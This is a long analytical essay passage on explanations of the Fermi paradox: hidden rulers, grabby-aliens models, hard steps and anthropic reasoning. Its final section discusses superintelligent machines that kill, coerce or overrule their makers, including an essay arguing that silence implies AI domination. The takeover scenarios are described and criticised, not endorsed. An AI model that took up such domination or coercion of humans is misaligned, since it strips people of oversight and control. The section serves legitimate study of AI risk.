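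In 2021, Hanson returned to the idea of a strong central government in *UFOs*, an essay on his blog Overcoming Bias, where he asked what would have to be true if some UFOs were alien craft. In his scenario, life begins on a very rare world and reaches the cloud in which the Sun formed. That stellar nursery holds thousands of young stars packed close together, with many rocks flying between them, so life spreads quickly to them all. The stars then drift apart, and life evolves separately on their planets for billions of years.

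One of these sibling worlds produces a civilisation millions of years before ours. It looks for its relatives, finds simple life on Earth and sends an expedition to wait for something more advanced. It could spread through the Galaxy but has not visibly changed it, so Hanson infers that it enforces a rule against doing so. Its visitors are here to make sure we comply. They occasionally let us glimpse them so that we will come to see them as our superiors and follow their lead.

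Hanson also suggests why a world government would ban distant colonies. It could try to control them through surveillance, embedded political officers and the threat of destruction, but a ban would be much easier. Independent colonies could threaten its leaders' status and escape its regulations, which might include bans on advanced artificial intelligence or nuclear-powered spaceships. The ban starts as a limit on the government's own people, and it suppresses outsiders when the government applies it to us.

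Hanson's scenario explains better than other versions of the hypothesis how a dominant power could have rivals to suppress while other galaxies look untouched. If civilisations are common, it is hard to explain why those galaxies show no sign of them. In Hanson's scenario, life is so rare that those galaxies are empty, but we have an older neighbour because both of us descend from the same source. The ruler also has to watch only thousands of sibling stars, not the whole Galaxy.

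A reader replying on Overcoming Bias objects that the siblings should by now have scattered across the Milky Way, so it would be strange for aliens to cross the Galaxy, visit only our star and not expand. Common ancestry gives them a reason to choose us, but the distance creates a more serious problem. The government bans colonies because it cannot easily control people far from home. An expedition that has waited near Earth for millions of years would be hard to control for the same reason, since it might be tens of thousands of light years from home. The scenario is consistent only if the crew is very reliable, perhaps made up of machines with fixed goals.

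Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on reasoning and artificial intelligence, doubts the part about status. According to *Point by point reply to Yudkowsky on UFOs*, he argues that aliens willing to influence us could rewrite our brains, and that aliens who wanted to leave us alone would leave no sign of themselves. Disreputable stories about UFOs would be a strange way to earn our respect. The reply stresses that Hanson's account only describes what aliens would probably be like if they were behind the sightings. That is a fair summary of Hanson's claim, but Yudkowsky's objection still makes it less likely that aliens are behind the sightings.

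Hanson considers related life from the Sun's nursery the most likely way for such aliens to be here, but Econlib's *Alien Bet*, by the economist Bryan Caplan, reports that Hanson doubts they are. Hanson paid Caplan $10 in 2021. If Caplan ever becomes convinced that aliens have visited the Earth during the two men's lifetimes, he must pay Hanson $10,000, plus 5 per cent for every year since the bet. For someone who could otherwise earn 5 per cent a year, the bet is worthwhile if the chance of winning is above 1 in 1,000. This suggests that Hanson put the chance of convincing evidence at least that high. That chance covers any alien visit, not only the sibling scenario.

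No evidence establishes that such visitors exist. Crawford sees no logical connection between unexplained sightings and alien technology, and no persuasive evidence of one. He adds that visitors here today would imply a crowded Galaxy, for which there is no other evidence. The sibling scenario needs only two civilisations, so this last argument does not count against it, but the first two still do.

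### What would count against a hidden ruler

Universe Today summarises Ball's hypothesis as a prediction that we will never find the zookeepers, because they don't want us to and have the technology to prevent it. *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System* (2011) treats deliberate concealment by an advanced civilisation as completely untestable. The paper separates this from versions of the zoo hypothesis that we can test, such as one in which a probe has escaped notice only because the asteroid belt is large, since a search can find it.

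That claim is too strong for a ruler with limited powers. Hanson suggested that astronomers look for renegade broadcasters across the universe, and an unmistakable message from one would refute the idea that every visible region is under effective control. The 2015 proposal aims instead to invite the watchers to reveal themselves. A reply would settle the matter, but a ruler that wanted to stay hidden would not answer, so we would learn almost nothing from silence.

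Crawford proposes searching the Moon's soil for debris that even a careful ruler might fail to hide. Any civilisation that works in space produces debris, and the light of its star pushes the smallest specks into interstellar space. Some of these "Arkhipov particles", perhaps fragments of unusual alloys a thousandth of a millimetre across, should land on the Moon and stay there. Finding them would show that others had existed and that the concealment was imperfect. Finding none after a thorough search would suggest that few civilisations had ever worked in space. But a ruler that confined newcomers to their home planets would also have prevented most of the debris, so finding none could mean either an early, strict ban or an empty Galaxy.

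Telescopes could provide another clue. Crawford points out that rich biospheres are hard to hide, and that a planet like Earth might produce technological species dozens of times over a billion years or more. If living worlds turn out to be common but show no signs of technology, that would hint at hidden civilisations, but it would fit equally well with a hard step between complex life and technology. If living worlds are very rare, a ruler would have had few possible rivals, and there would be much less need for the hypothesis. Crawford thinks that interstellar probes may eventually be necessary to resolve the ambiguity.

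Sending those probes would test whether such a ban exists. In Barlow's plan for human exploration, the first ones reach the nearest stars 400 to 2,000 years after launch. If people then settled those systems and nobody intervened, a ban on all expansion would be hard to believe. A defender could say that the ruler forbids only larger projects, such as taking stars apart. But each narrowing of the ban allows rivals to do more, so the Galaxy should contain more for us to see.

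The most extreme form of concealment would be to fake the sky. *The Planetarium Hypothesis* (Baxter, 2001) suggests that we may live in an artificial universe, perhaps a virtual-reality "planetarium", designed to look empty. Baxter used quantum physics and thermodynamics to estimate the energy that simulations of different sizes would need. He found that a civilisation that commanded the energy of a whole galaxy could perfectly simulate a world containing our present civilisation, but that no conceivable virtual-reality generator could do the same for a coherent human culture spread over about 100 light years.

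This makes one version testable in principle. Ships that left the Sun in opposite directions at a tenth of light speed would be 100 light years apart after 500 years. If humans eventually filled that region and it still behaved like real space down to the smallest detail, they could not be inside Baxter's perfect planetarium.

The makers might not need a perfect simulation, though. They could fake only what our instruments measured, or stop the ships before the simulation became too demanding. Baxter's limit also assumes that the laws of physics we observe hold outside the planetarium, but the makers could have given the display different laws. If they can adjust the display to match any result, no observation can be evidence for or against them. The planetarium hypothesis also undermines the reason for proposing it. We expect other civilizations because we see billions of old stars and planets,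 but if the sky is fake, we no longer know that those stars and planets exist.

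## Suppression by occupation: expanding civilisations and the places observers find themselves

Unlike a ruler that forbids others to expand, a civilisation that takes every star it can reach does not have to watch others, because nobody can evolve on a planet it has already settled or dismantled. In *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox*, Berezin (2018) suggests that the first life to achieve interstellar travel necessarily eradicates all its competitors in this way.

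Berezin doubts that an expanding civilisation would destroy others on purpose. Most likely it would not notice them, just as a construction crew may not notice an anthill. Even if its members tried to avoid harming others, their self-replicating probes might still do so. A single bad actor would be enough, such as a rogue AI that fills a whole supercluster of galaxies with copies of itself. Berezin explains our own survival by the anthropic principle: only those whom no such expansion has reached can wonder about it. He concludes that we are the first to arrive and will most likely be the last to leave.

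### Two claims in Berezin's argument

Berezin combines a claim about how civilisations behave with an observation selection effect like the one for deadly probes. The explanation comes from the selection effect, which works the same way whether the expansion was careless or hostile. *Exploration of M31 via Black-Hole Slingshots and the "Intergalactic Imperative"* (2022), for example, imagines civilisations that deliberately colonise every planet in every galaxy they can reach to defend themselves. Observers would still find themselves only in places those civilisations had not colonised.

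We can learn little about how common expanders are from the fact that none has come here, since every newly evolved species would find the same. We have to look for other evidence, such as how early we evolved and what we see in distant galaxies. This selection effect does not make it likely that any given planet escapes expanders.

The effect also does not show that we are the first anywhere, since an older civilisation may be expanding outside our past light cone. The prediction that we will be the last to leave depends entirely on the claim about behaviour being true of us. One expanding civilisation is enough to keep others from evolving in a region, but Berezin's prediction about humans relies on the word "necessarily", which he supports with little beyond the general tendency of life to grow.

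The sixth premise of the argument for a dominant power was that the power has let humanity survive. On Berezin's account, this premise is false because no power has arrived. Occupation elsewhere therefore cannot explain why the Milky Way is quiet.

### Hard steps

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) presents a numerical model of occupation. It calls a civilisation "grabby" if it expands fast, visibly changes the space it occupies and prevents others like us from arising there. The model starts from the physicist Brandon Carter's 1983 argument about how long intelligence takes to evolve.

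Carter noticed that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's ten-billion-year life, as Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) recount in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. He assumed that the time intelligence takes to evolve is independent of how long stars live, so the two could have differed enormously. If intelligence usually evolved in far less than ten billion years, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it usually took about ten billion, the match would be a coincidence. Carter preferred a third possibility, that it usually takes far longer. Intelligence would then never evolve on most planets in the time available, and on the few where it did, it would tend to appear late.

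The delay comes from hard steps. Carter's *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines these as essential steps that are against the odds within the time allowed. Suppose a step takes a years on average, and a planet stays habitable for T years, where T is much shorter than a. The chance that the step happens in time is about T/a. For n such steps in a row, the chance is about

Tⁿ / (n! × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ)

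Harder steps make this number smaller, but it always grows as the nth power of the time available. Cancer researchers have used the same mathematics since 1953, because a human tumour typically needs six or seven rare mutations in a single cell.

Hanson's example of the burglar and the locks showed that when all the hard steps succeed in time, each takes about equally long on average, however hard it was, and the time left over at the end is about as long as each step. Hanson and colleagues use this to estimate the number of hard steps on Earth, taking its habitable period as about 5.4 billion years. Life appeared after about 0.4 billion years, which suggests 12.5 hard steps. Complex life has about 1.1 billion years left, which suggests 3.9. The number is very uncertain, because these estimates differ by a factor of three and come from a single planet. Hanson and colleagues' model applies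 the power law to galaxy-sized volumes as well as to planets. They use a power of 6 as a middle value and treat anything from 3 to 12 as plausible.

### Why humans seem early

With a power of 6, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as another is a million times as likely to produce intelligence. About 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun, and some last roughly 2,000 times as long. The universe is 13.8 billion years old, but the average star will shine for more than five trillion years, according to Grabby Aliens, the model's website. If planets around small, long-lived stars are suitable for life, nearly all intelligent species should appear in the distant future.

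Hanson and colleagues calculated how early we are under many combinations of assumptions about star formation, planet lifetimes and the number of hard steps. They found that more than 99 per cent of advanced life should arise after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

Their explanation is that grabby civilisations set a deadline. If these civilisations will soon fill the universe, no other species can evolve independently after that, even though small stars will keep burning for trillions of years. Any species that evolves independently must therefore do so early, as we did. This would be suppression on the largest scale, even if nobody intended it, and it would mostly affect species that would otherwise have evolved in the future.

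### The three parameters and the results

In the model, grabby civilisations start at random places, expand in all directions at the same speed and stop only where they meet one another. Three numbers describe the whole pattern:

- The power says how steeply the rate of new civilisations rises with time. Hanson and colleagues estimate it from the history of life on Earth.
- The time constant says how soon civilisations start to appear. To estimate it, they treat our date as a random draw from the dates at which grabby civilisations begin.
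- The expansion speed comes from the fact that we see no occupied regions in the sky.

The second estimate does not assume that humans will ever expand. Hanson and colleagues compare it to judging a planet's gravity by how high you think you could jump, without actually jumping. However, because the model uses our date to set the deadline, it does not independently predict that date. A deadline does make a date like ours typical, which counts in the model's favour.

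The model implies that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume, and that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At the galaxy density Hanson and colleagues use, neighbouring civilisations would then be roughly 370 million to 2.5 billion light years apart.

If our descendants expand too, they should meet another civilisation in about 200 million to 2 billion years, depending on the parameters. With a power of 6 and expansion at half the speed of light, the middle half of the results runs from 490 million to 2.2 billion years. With a power of 12 and three-quarters of light speed, it runs from 190 million to 880 million years. If we stayed at home, others would take more than twice as long to reach us, because they would have to cover the whole distance themselves.

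On this model, dominant powers may already exist, but each is regional and none has reached us. They may not be singletons, because Hanson and colleagues expect expansion to result from competition among many uncoordinated groups. An occupied region might therefore have no supreme authority, but it would stop newcomers from evolving just as effectively as a region that had one.

The model also allows for "quiet" civilisations, which never expand or don't last. On the middle estimate, there would have to be more than 10,000 quiet civilisations for every grabby one for us to expect that even one other civilisation had existed in the Milky Way before now. For us to expect one to be active today, the ratio would have to be more than ten million to one, if a quiet civilisation lasts a million years. So unless expansion is extremely rare, our Galaxy has probably never held another civilisation,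 and suppression would not be the reason for its silence.

### Why fast expanders are rarely seen

We might not see other civilisations even if they hold nearly half the universe, because a fast-expanding one arrives soon after its first light does. Suppose a civilisation a billion light years away starts expanding at 0.8 of the speed of light, ignoring the expansion of the universe. The light from its beginning reaches us after a billion years and the front of the expansion after 1.25 billion, so we can watch it coming only during the last 250 million years. In that time its near edge seems to cross a billion light years, four times as fast as light, because the front follows so closely behind the light it gives off.

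For a civilisation at distance d that expands at speed v, the period of visibility is

d/v − d/c

The shorter the time between an expansion becoming visible and reaching us, the less likely we are to be living in that time. An expansion that began at a given past date would be visible here by now if it started within a certain volume of space. If it spreads at speed v, and c is the speed of light, it would already have reached us from a fraction v³/c³ of that volume. At 0.8 of light speed this fraction is 51 per cent, and if any expansion had begun there at that date, we would not be here to observe it.

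Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, gives formulas for how many expanders should have reached a given place and how many should be visible from it. They imply that if expanders already hold a share f of space, an observer outside their territory sees none of them with probability

(1 − f)^(c³/v³ − 1)

The last column of the table is an original calculation from this formula, with f set at 40 per cent. The other columns are for a civilisation that starts a billion light years away.

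| Speed of expansion | Front arrives after | Visible beforehand for | Chance of seeing no expanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 of light speed | 10 billion years | 9 billion years | practically zero |
| 0.5 | 2 billion years | 1 billion years | 3% |
| 0.8 | 1.25 billion years | 250 million years | 61% |
| 0.99 | 1.01 billion years | 10 million years | 98% |

Hanson and colleagues infer from our empty sky that grabby civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light. They have to assume that such civilisations exist, since a universe without any would look just as empty. They also assume that occupied galaxies look different enough for us to have noticed. If the differences are subtle, expansion could be slower, and astronomers might find the borders of occupied regions as long circular arcs across the sky.

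The astronomer David Kipping objects that assuming near-light speed is a "Get Out of Jail Free card", because no experiment could refute the existence of aliens too fast to be seen. Hanson replies, in Overcoming Bias' *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, that our own engineering will teach us how fast civilisations can travel long before we meet one. The table supports him. If nothing could travel between galaxies at more than half the speed of light, a universe 40 per cent occupied would have only a 3 per cent chance of looking empty to us, which would count heavily against the model.

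It could also fail that test. The astrophysicist Avi Loeb argues that travel close to light speed needs unrealistic amounts of energy and shielding. Hanson answers that promising designs already exist for travel at 0.15 of light speed, and that civilisations millions of years ahead of us should do better. They would need to travel much faster, because at 0.15 of light speed the chance of an empty sky is again practically zero.

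### Whether we are really early

Kipping's simpler explanation for our date is that small red stars cannot support creatures like us. Their planets are exposed to flares, and many keep one side permanently facing the star. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2019) gives this view some support. It reports that if the hard-step model is true, we are unlikely to find ourselves at a yellow star unless planets with a permanent day side are uninhabitable.

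Hanson and colleagues think this kind of explanation assumes that intelligence can arise only in much the way it did on Earth. Ocean-covered worlds seem to be common and would avoid most of the problems. They also find that we are somewhat early even if small stars are excluded. With a power of 6 and no planet habitable for more than 10 billion years, we would still be among the first 10.6 per cent. But a one-in-ten coincidence needs much less explaining than a one-in-a-hundred one. If Kipping is right about red stars, our early appearance is only weak evidence that others will soon fill the universe.

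Kipping also doubts the hard steps. He thinks intelligence may be almost inevitable on a planet like ours, given a few billion years, and that hardly any civilisation becomes grabby. Hanson objects that this would require an extremely strong filter ahead of us. The observable universe has about 10²⁴ stars. If even one in a million had produced a civilisation like ours, there would be 10¹⁸ of them, and each one's chance of becoming grabby would have to be around 1 in 10¹⁸ or less. Hanson finds this hard to believe because rough calculations suggest that interstellar colonisation is possible.

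A reader replying to Hanson suggests that suppression could make the chance this small. If the quiet, well-coordinated aliens of Hanson's UFO scenario had arisen unusually early, and had enforced their ban beyond their own galaxy, hardly any civilisation in a huge volume of space would ever become grabby. A single cause would then explain what would otherwise require 10¹⁸ separate failures. But as we saw, even a lead of 300 million years would let a civilisation cover only a few thousand galaxies, so the first civilisation would have had to be billions of years ahead of the rest.

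Mills and colleagues offer the most detailed case against hard steps. They examine the five events that researchers propose most often:

- the origin of life
- photosynthesis that releases oxygen
- complex cells
- animals
- *Homo sapiens*

Each seems to have happened only once, which is the main reason to think it improbable. Mills and colleagues suggest other reasons why an event might look unique.

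One possibility is that the other cases died out. More than a billion years ago, a complex cell absorbed a photosynthetic bacterium, and all land plants descend from that cell. This event long looked unique, until biologists recognised that an amoeba, *Paulinella*, had done something very similar only 90 to 140 million years ago. They know of just three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*. If these had lived and died out in the remote past, we would probably never have learned of them.

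Another possibility is that the first success prevented later ones. The first bacteria to release oxygen may have outcompeted any others that were beginning to evolve the same ability, and the oxygen destroyed the conditions in which life had begun. This is suppression by occupation on a single planet. Such an event could be likely on any suitable world and still happen only once on each.

Mills and colleagues explain our late arrival by the slow development of Earth's environment, which had to become suitable before animals, for instance, could evolve. If the environment determines the timing on other planets too, a planet that stays habitable for a trillion years need not take much longer than Earth to produce its first intelligent species, and much of the puzzle about when we appeared disappears.

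They don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, and they note that the five events are spaced fairly evenly, about 0.84 billion years apart on average, as the model predicts. Five dates from one planet are too few to show whether the model is right. But if the steps were easy, the case for a deadline would be weaker and the case for a later obstacle, possibly a suppressor, would be stronger.

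### Why we are not citizens of an occupied galaxy

The puzzle about our date depends on the self-sampling assumption, the rule that we should reason as if we were picked at random from all observers of some relevant kind. Barta (2023), in *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox*, argues that this rule also counts against grabby civilisations. If it is surprising that we don't live around a red star, it should be even more surprising that we aren't grabby aliens, since they would fill most of space for most of the future.

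Ken Olum made a similar argument in 2004, which Ćirković discusses in *Too Early?* Suppose a large civilisation has 10¹⁹ members and a small one like ours has 10¹⁰. Even if nine civilisations in ten are small, only about one observer in 110 million belongs to a small one. On this reasoning, we should almost certainly be living in a civilisation that spans its galaxy.

One reply is to count only observers whose species evolved on the planet where they live, as Hanson and colleagues in effect do. Barta objects that this is arbitrary, because we could just as well count only observers around yellow stars, and then there would be nothing to explain. The choice is more reasonable than he allows, because a theory about when species evolve predicts those dates, not how many descendants each species has later. Still, the self-sampling assumption includes no rule for choosing whom to count, and the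 case for a deadline depends on that choice.

Another reply is that occupied regions contain hardly any observers. Barta considers civilisations that expand using automatic probes or consist of unconscious machines. He finds these ideas unappealing because a civilisation that spreads so eagerly would presumably populate what it takes. His objection is fair for ordinary colonists but weaker for a dominant power that takes territory only to keep rivals out, since machines could hold the space without anyone living there.

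### If our existence is evidence for many like us

The main alternative, the self-indication assumption, favours each hypothesis in proportion to the number of observers it predicts in exactly our situation. The number of other observers who will live later, around red stars or in occupied galaxies, makes no difference. Under this assumption, our early date is no longer a puzzle and Barta's objection no longer applies, but Hanson and colleagues lose their main reason for believing in a deadline.

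The assumption provides a different reason. Olson starts from almost complete ignorance of how often expanding civilisations arise, giving equal weight to every power of ten. Self-indication raises the estimate, because worlds where civilisations often arise contain more observers like us. But if expanders were too common, they would have left almost no empty space for us to evolve in. Between them, these two effects narrow the estimate to about three powers of ten, and the chance that at least one expander is visible somewhere in the sky comes out as

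1 − v³/c³

At 0.8 of light speed this is 49 per cent, and at half light speed it is 88 per cent. Even if a perfect search found no expanders, Olson's formulas would imply that they hold a substantial part of the universe. For expansion at 0.8 of light speed, their expected share is about 34 per cent today, and only about 1 per cent of the universe would remain untouched in the end. The 34 per cent figure is close to the one Hanson and colleagues reach by quite different reasoning.

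Olson regards the self-indication assumption as the weakest part of his argument. He cites the thought experiment of the "presumptuous philosopher", who is so sure that life must be plentiful that he keeps betting on it even as experimental evidence against it accumulates. The assumption deserves some suspicion because it turns almost total ignorance into a fairly precise number.

*Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (Olson and Ord, 2021) applies the same assumption, self-indication, to the fastest speed at which civilisations can expand, v, and the chance that a civilisation at our stage ever expands, q. Self-indication divides the prior probability of each speed by v³ and of each value of q by q, because slow or rare expansion leaves more room for civilisations like ours. Someone who thought 0.1 and 0.9 of light speed equally likely would become 99.9 per cent sure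 of the lower speed.

A perfect survey that found no expanders would exactly cancel the shift towards low speeds, leaving us with our initial beliefs about speed. Hanson and colleagues instead treat the empty sky as evidence that expansion is fast. Their conclusion therefore depends on how one reasons about observers as well as on what astronomers see.

Whatever surveys find, only our own successful expansion could cancel the shift towards a low q. Olson and Ord show that the same shift applies to every independent obstacle that all civilisations at our stage must face, including the dangers that could wipe them out. They suggest that progress in spaceflight will test this pessimism. If very high speeds prove practical, self-indication will have made a bad prediction about v, and we would have less reason to trust what it implies about q.

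The choice between these rules affects more than the two quantities that Olson and Ord studied. Tristan Cook has since replicated and extended the grabby model, in work cited by *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022), but a better model of expansion is not enough to determine which rule to use.

Self-indication also affects the probability that a ruler is already here, because a ruler that confines young civilisations without killing them allows many observers like us to exist. In the earlier invented example of Bayes' rule, a hidden dominant power ended with a probability of 1.9 per cent. Suppose that a Galaxy with such a power and a Galaxy where civilisations fail early would each contain 1,000 civilisations at our stage, and that the other two hypotheses would give only one. Self-indication would then raise the probability of the power to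 about 4 per cent and that of early failure to about 96 per cent. Olson and Ord report that Katja Grace used similar reasoning to argue that a filter lies ahead of us. This reasoning makes an empty Galaxy very improbable, but it does not favour a hidden ruler over civilisations that ruin themselves.

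## Superintelligent machines that destroy or confine their makers, and whether one exists on Earth

If civilisations usually ruin themselves, they might do it by building a superintelligence, a machine that outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task. Such a machine could stop its makers from expanding by killing or ruling them. If it did not expand either, it would be an internal limit, because it would hold back only the civilisation that built it.

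### Two centuries of radio

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), the astronomer Michael Garrett proposes that AI brings down almost every technological civilisation within 100 to 200 years. He describes two ways this could happen. Rival groups might give AI systems control of their weapons, and the systems might escalate a conflict faster than anyone intended, perhaps into a nuclear war that destroys the machines as well as their makers. Or a superintelligence might decide that its makers use too much energy and space, and eliminate them.

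A civilisation spread over several planets could survive a disaster on one of them and learn from it. Garrett expects superintelligence to arrive, perhaps within decades, before there is a self-sustaining settlement on another planet, which may take centuries. He thinks every civilisation would face this mismatch, because AI can improve through computation alone, while space travel has to overcome limits on energy and materials. He therefore recommends regulating AI and settling other planets sooner. A reader of Centauri Dreams doubts that settlement would help, since superintelligent machines could reach a colony before the colonists did.

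Garrett uses an optimistic version of the Drake equation, in which a new civilisation starts broadcasting somewhere in the Galaxy about once a century. If each lasts 100 to 200 years, only one or two are broadcasting at any time. Current radio telescopes cover only a small part of the sky at once, so they would probably miss the signals.

This explains the lack of signals much better than the lack of machines. If one civilisation arose each century, 50 million would have arisen in the past 5 billion years. Even if each had only a 1 in 70 million chance of leaving behind a machine that spread through the Galaxy, the odds that at least one did so would be about even. Garrett thinks machines would be especially suited to exploring space, and he takes their absence as further evidence of a filter. His filter must therefore destroy the machines too. A war might do that, but he gives no reason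 why a superintelligence that had defeated its makers would then die. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) makes the same objection, that a machine culture should be visible to us.

The disaster would also have to come before a civilisation has self-replicating probes. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* points out that a later disaster cannot explain the silence, because the probes would carry on without their makers.

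Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, suggests that we see no alien machines because civilisations die out through depopulation, and their machines remain tools that stop working once nobody is left. He infers from the empty sky that machines never become conscious, since otherwise we would see them colonising the universe. But a probe without consciousness could still copy itself if it worked without supervision, which any probe sent to another star would have to do anyway.

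### Whether the machine would stay at home

A forum post, *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard*, uses this objection to argue about where the filter lies. Once a civilisation has advanced AI, the AI could easily colonise the universe, so whatever prevents colonisation must act before AI appears. If AI is easy to build, humanity is already close to that point, and the filter must be behind us. The only alternative is that AI is much harder than it looks. That has become less plausible now that, according to Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*, the leading models can write and refine their own software. The article leaves open whether this will ever lead to superintelligence.

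The argument assumes that a machine able to defeat its makers would also want more than its home system can provide. *Could AI be the Great Filter?* (Bailey 2023) discusses two relevant claims by Bostrom. The orthogonality thesis is that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that machines with very different final goals have reasons to seek the same means, such as resources, power and their own survival. Instrumental convergence supports the forum post's assumption, but orthogonality allows exceptions, because a very intelligent machine might have a goal it can complete within its home system.

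Readers of the post disagreed about how common such exceptions would be. One suggested that the machines most likely to kill their makers are failed prototypes and weapons, and that cautious designers would have limited both to goals on one planet. Others replied that a machine with a local goal can still use unlimited resources. A machine told to produce as much as possible of something in one place could always use more energy, and a machine with a finite task could keep using resources to become more certain that it had succeeded.

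These replies are convincing only for goals without a deadline. A machine that must finish within a century cannot use material from more than 50 light years away, because the round trip would take over a century even at light speed. A machine that must keep something safe forever has a reason to leave, since the Sun will eventually die. A single machine with an open-ended goal could fill the Galaxy, so machines that outlived their makers can explain the silence only if nearly all of them had goals that were finite or had a deadline.

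Even a machine with no wish to expand might still act beyond its home system. As one reader observed, many moral outlooks would lead a machine not to colonise the universe, but far fewer would lead it to let potential rivals do so. A machine that wanted to stay safe would have to watch other stars and stop anyone who might threaten it, which would make it an external suppressor. Bailey similarly imagines that the filter is the machine offspring of the first species to build them, which travel through space and destroy any biological competitors that reveal themselves. This would be a version of the deadly-probe hypothesis, with the same problem of explaining why we have survived.

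Martin Rees and Mario Livio suggested in 2024 that machines need not be expansionist, because natural selection would not shape them. In *We take it for granted that evolution supports expansion*, the Earth scientist Craig Walton replies that it would, because copies spread across the Galaxy would have to adapt to local materials and energy, and would then diverge and compete, as Hanson expected of distant colonies. Walton also finds it contrived that a machine would be aggressive enough to kill its makers and then never expand.

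Walton's reply also suggests why a machine might stay at home. If expansion would lead its copies to change their goals, a machine that wanted to preserve its own goals might refuse to make any copies. But careful error correction might prevent those changes, and a machine that believed it could prevent them would no longer have this reason to stay.

Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, offers a simple test of whether a civilisation should send backups of itself to other stars. Let p be the chance that a local catastrophe would destroy it if it had no backup, V the value it places on survival, and c the cost of the backup. Sending one is rational if

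pV > c

Sending a backup could take very little energy. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at a hundredth of light speed carries as much energy as the sunlight that falls on a square kilometre near the Earth in about nine hours. Ivliev concludes that some civilisations would send backups, and that it is a strong assumption that all of them would refuse.

For a singleton, the test leaves out an important danger, because the backup might become a rival. If r is the chance that a backup would one day destroy the original, the condition becomes

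pV > c + rV

A ruler that thought r was at least as large as p would never send a backup, however few resources that took. This is a better reason for a powerful machine to stay small than a general indifference to space. But this reason depends on each machine's estimate of r, and one machine that trusted its copies would be enough to start an expansion.

Ivliev also doubts that we would see the expansion, because he expects small probes, archives and observatories that use little energy rather than machines that surround whole stars with collectors. He accepts that old civilisations of this kind should have left something in or near the solar system, and thinks the simplest explanation for finding nothing is that none arose within reach. If some did, the Galaxy might contain many machines that left home and that we have missed. In most of the simulations in *Artificial versus Biological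 Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020), artificial intelligence dominates the Milky Way, and the paper suggests that the machines are not interested in us. That might explain why nobody contacts us, but not why the machines have left so many stars apparently untouched.

### Whether silence implies domination

*The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination*, an essay posted on a forum in May 2026, argues that the silence is evidence for machines that rule their makers. Its argument has five steps:

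1. Either humanity is first, or something prevents civilisations like ours from changing space on a large scale.
2. Changing space on that scale requires enormous amounts of computing for design, robotics and planning.
3. A civilisation with that much computing will build general AI before it expands, because AI pays off sooner.
4. A biological species will not keep its own expansion small for long.
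5. Expansion therefore stays small only if an AI enforces the limit, and the AI must be powerful enough to overrule everyone.

The essay considers three ways such an AI might enforce the limit: killing its makers, persuading them or coercing them. Persuasion seems least likely, because everyone would have to stay persuaded for ever. Killing requires an AI that wants its makers dead and also chooses to stay small. Coercion seems most likely, because an AI could have many reasons for it, such as judging expansion dangerous, immoral or destabilising. The essay concludes that people who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals we intend, should doubt that humans can remain in charge and perhaps try to make the coercion humane.

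The first step too quickly dismisses the possibility that we are first. The essay accepts that humanity may be early, but says the claim that we are first is much harder to defend. That would be true if civilisations were common. If 1,000 arise in the Galaxy, one picked at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being first, but if only one ever arises, it is certain to be first. The essay would have to show that others are common, and the enormous uncertainty about the origin of life leaves a large chance that they are not. And if early civilisations usually occupy their regions, we should expect to find ourselves first anyway, because of the selection effect that Berezin relied on.

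Something other than AI could also be holding everyone back. Interstellar travel might be impossible, or an older power might destroy every newcomer.

The second and third steps are more plausible. Garrett also expects AI to come before settlement of other planets, and a machine that builds copies of itself in another star system would need considerable intelligence. But an AI could run a mine on an asteroid without being able to control a whole civilisation. If the first kind of AI arrives a few decades before the second, somebody may launch probes in between. Armstrong and Sandberg thought a few decades might be enough time to launch them.

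The fourth step matches Hanson's 1998 argument that control over our own genes would not free us from natural selection, because whoever reproduced most would still dominate the future. He thought that escaping selection would require global control over reproduction by a government "undemocratic enough" to keep competing groups from changing its policy through politics. Controlling only part of a species would not work. When imperial China closed itself to exploration for a time, competitors in Europe filled the gap.

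A dominating AI could provide the control that Hanson described. Hanson thinks such control is too unlikely to arise reliably, so he looks for the filter in biology. The essay instead infers from the silence that the control must exist, which follows only if the biological explanation has already failed.

The last step has the most serious problem. As noted earlier, internal limits are a weak explanation because the AIs of different worlds need not choose the same policy. For an even chance that none of 1,000 dominating AIs expands, each must have a 99.93 per cent chance of choosing to stay small. The essay gives no reason to expect such agreement. A reader objected that the sky shows no sign of large AI civilisations either, so whether AI dominates its makers is a separate question. The reply was that without domination we need to explain the restraint of both biological species and their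 machines. Needing only one explanation is an advantage, but the restraint of the machines remains unexplained.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how little the advantage helps. Suppose we start with equal confidence in three hypotheses: that no other civilisation arose, that ten arose and AI dominated all of them, and that ten arose and AI dominated none. Suppose a dominated civilisation has a 50 per cent chance of staying small, and any other civilisation a 1 per cent chance. The silence makes domination overwhelmingly more likely than ten undominated civilisations. But the chance that all ten dominated civilisations stay small is only about 1 in 1,000, while an empty Galaxy is certain to be silent. Given the silence, the probability of domination is therefore about 0.1 per cent, and an empty Galaxy has nearly all the rest. The self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses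 with more civilisations at our stage, would raise the probability of domination to only about 1 per cent.

If no other intelligent life arose, the silence is not evidence either way about whether AI will dominate humanity. Walton points out that we might be the first victims of a machine that then colonises the Galaxy. Alignment researchers may have good reasons to worry about domination, but those reasons have to come from the study of AI.

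The essay's argument would not depend on agreement if one early AI forced every other civilisation to stay small. But that AI would again be an external suppressor, and it would have to reach many stars without the large footprint that, according to the essay, such machines avoid.

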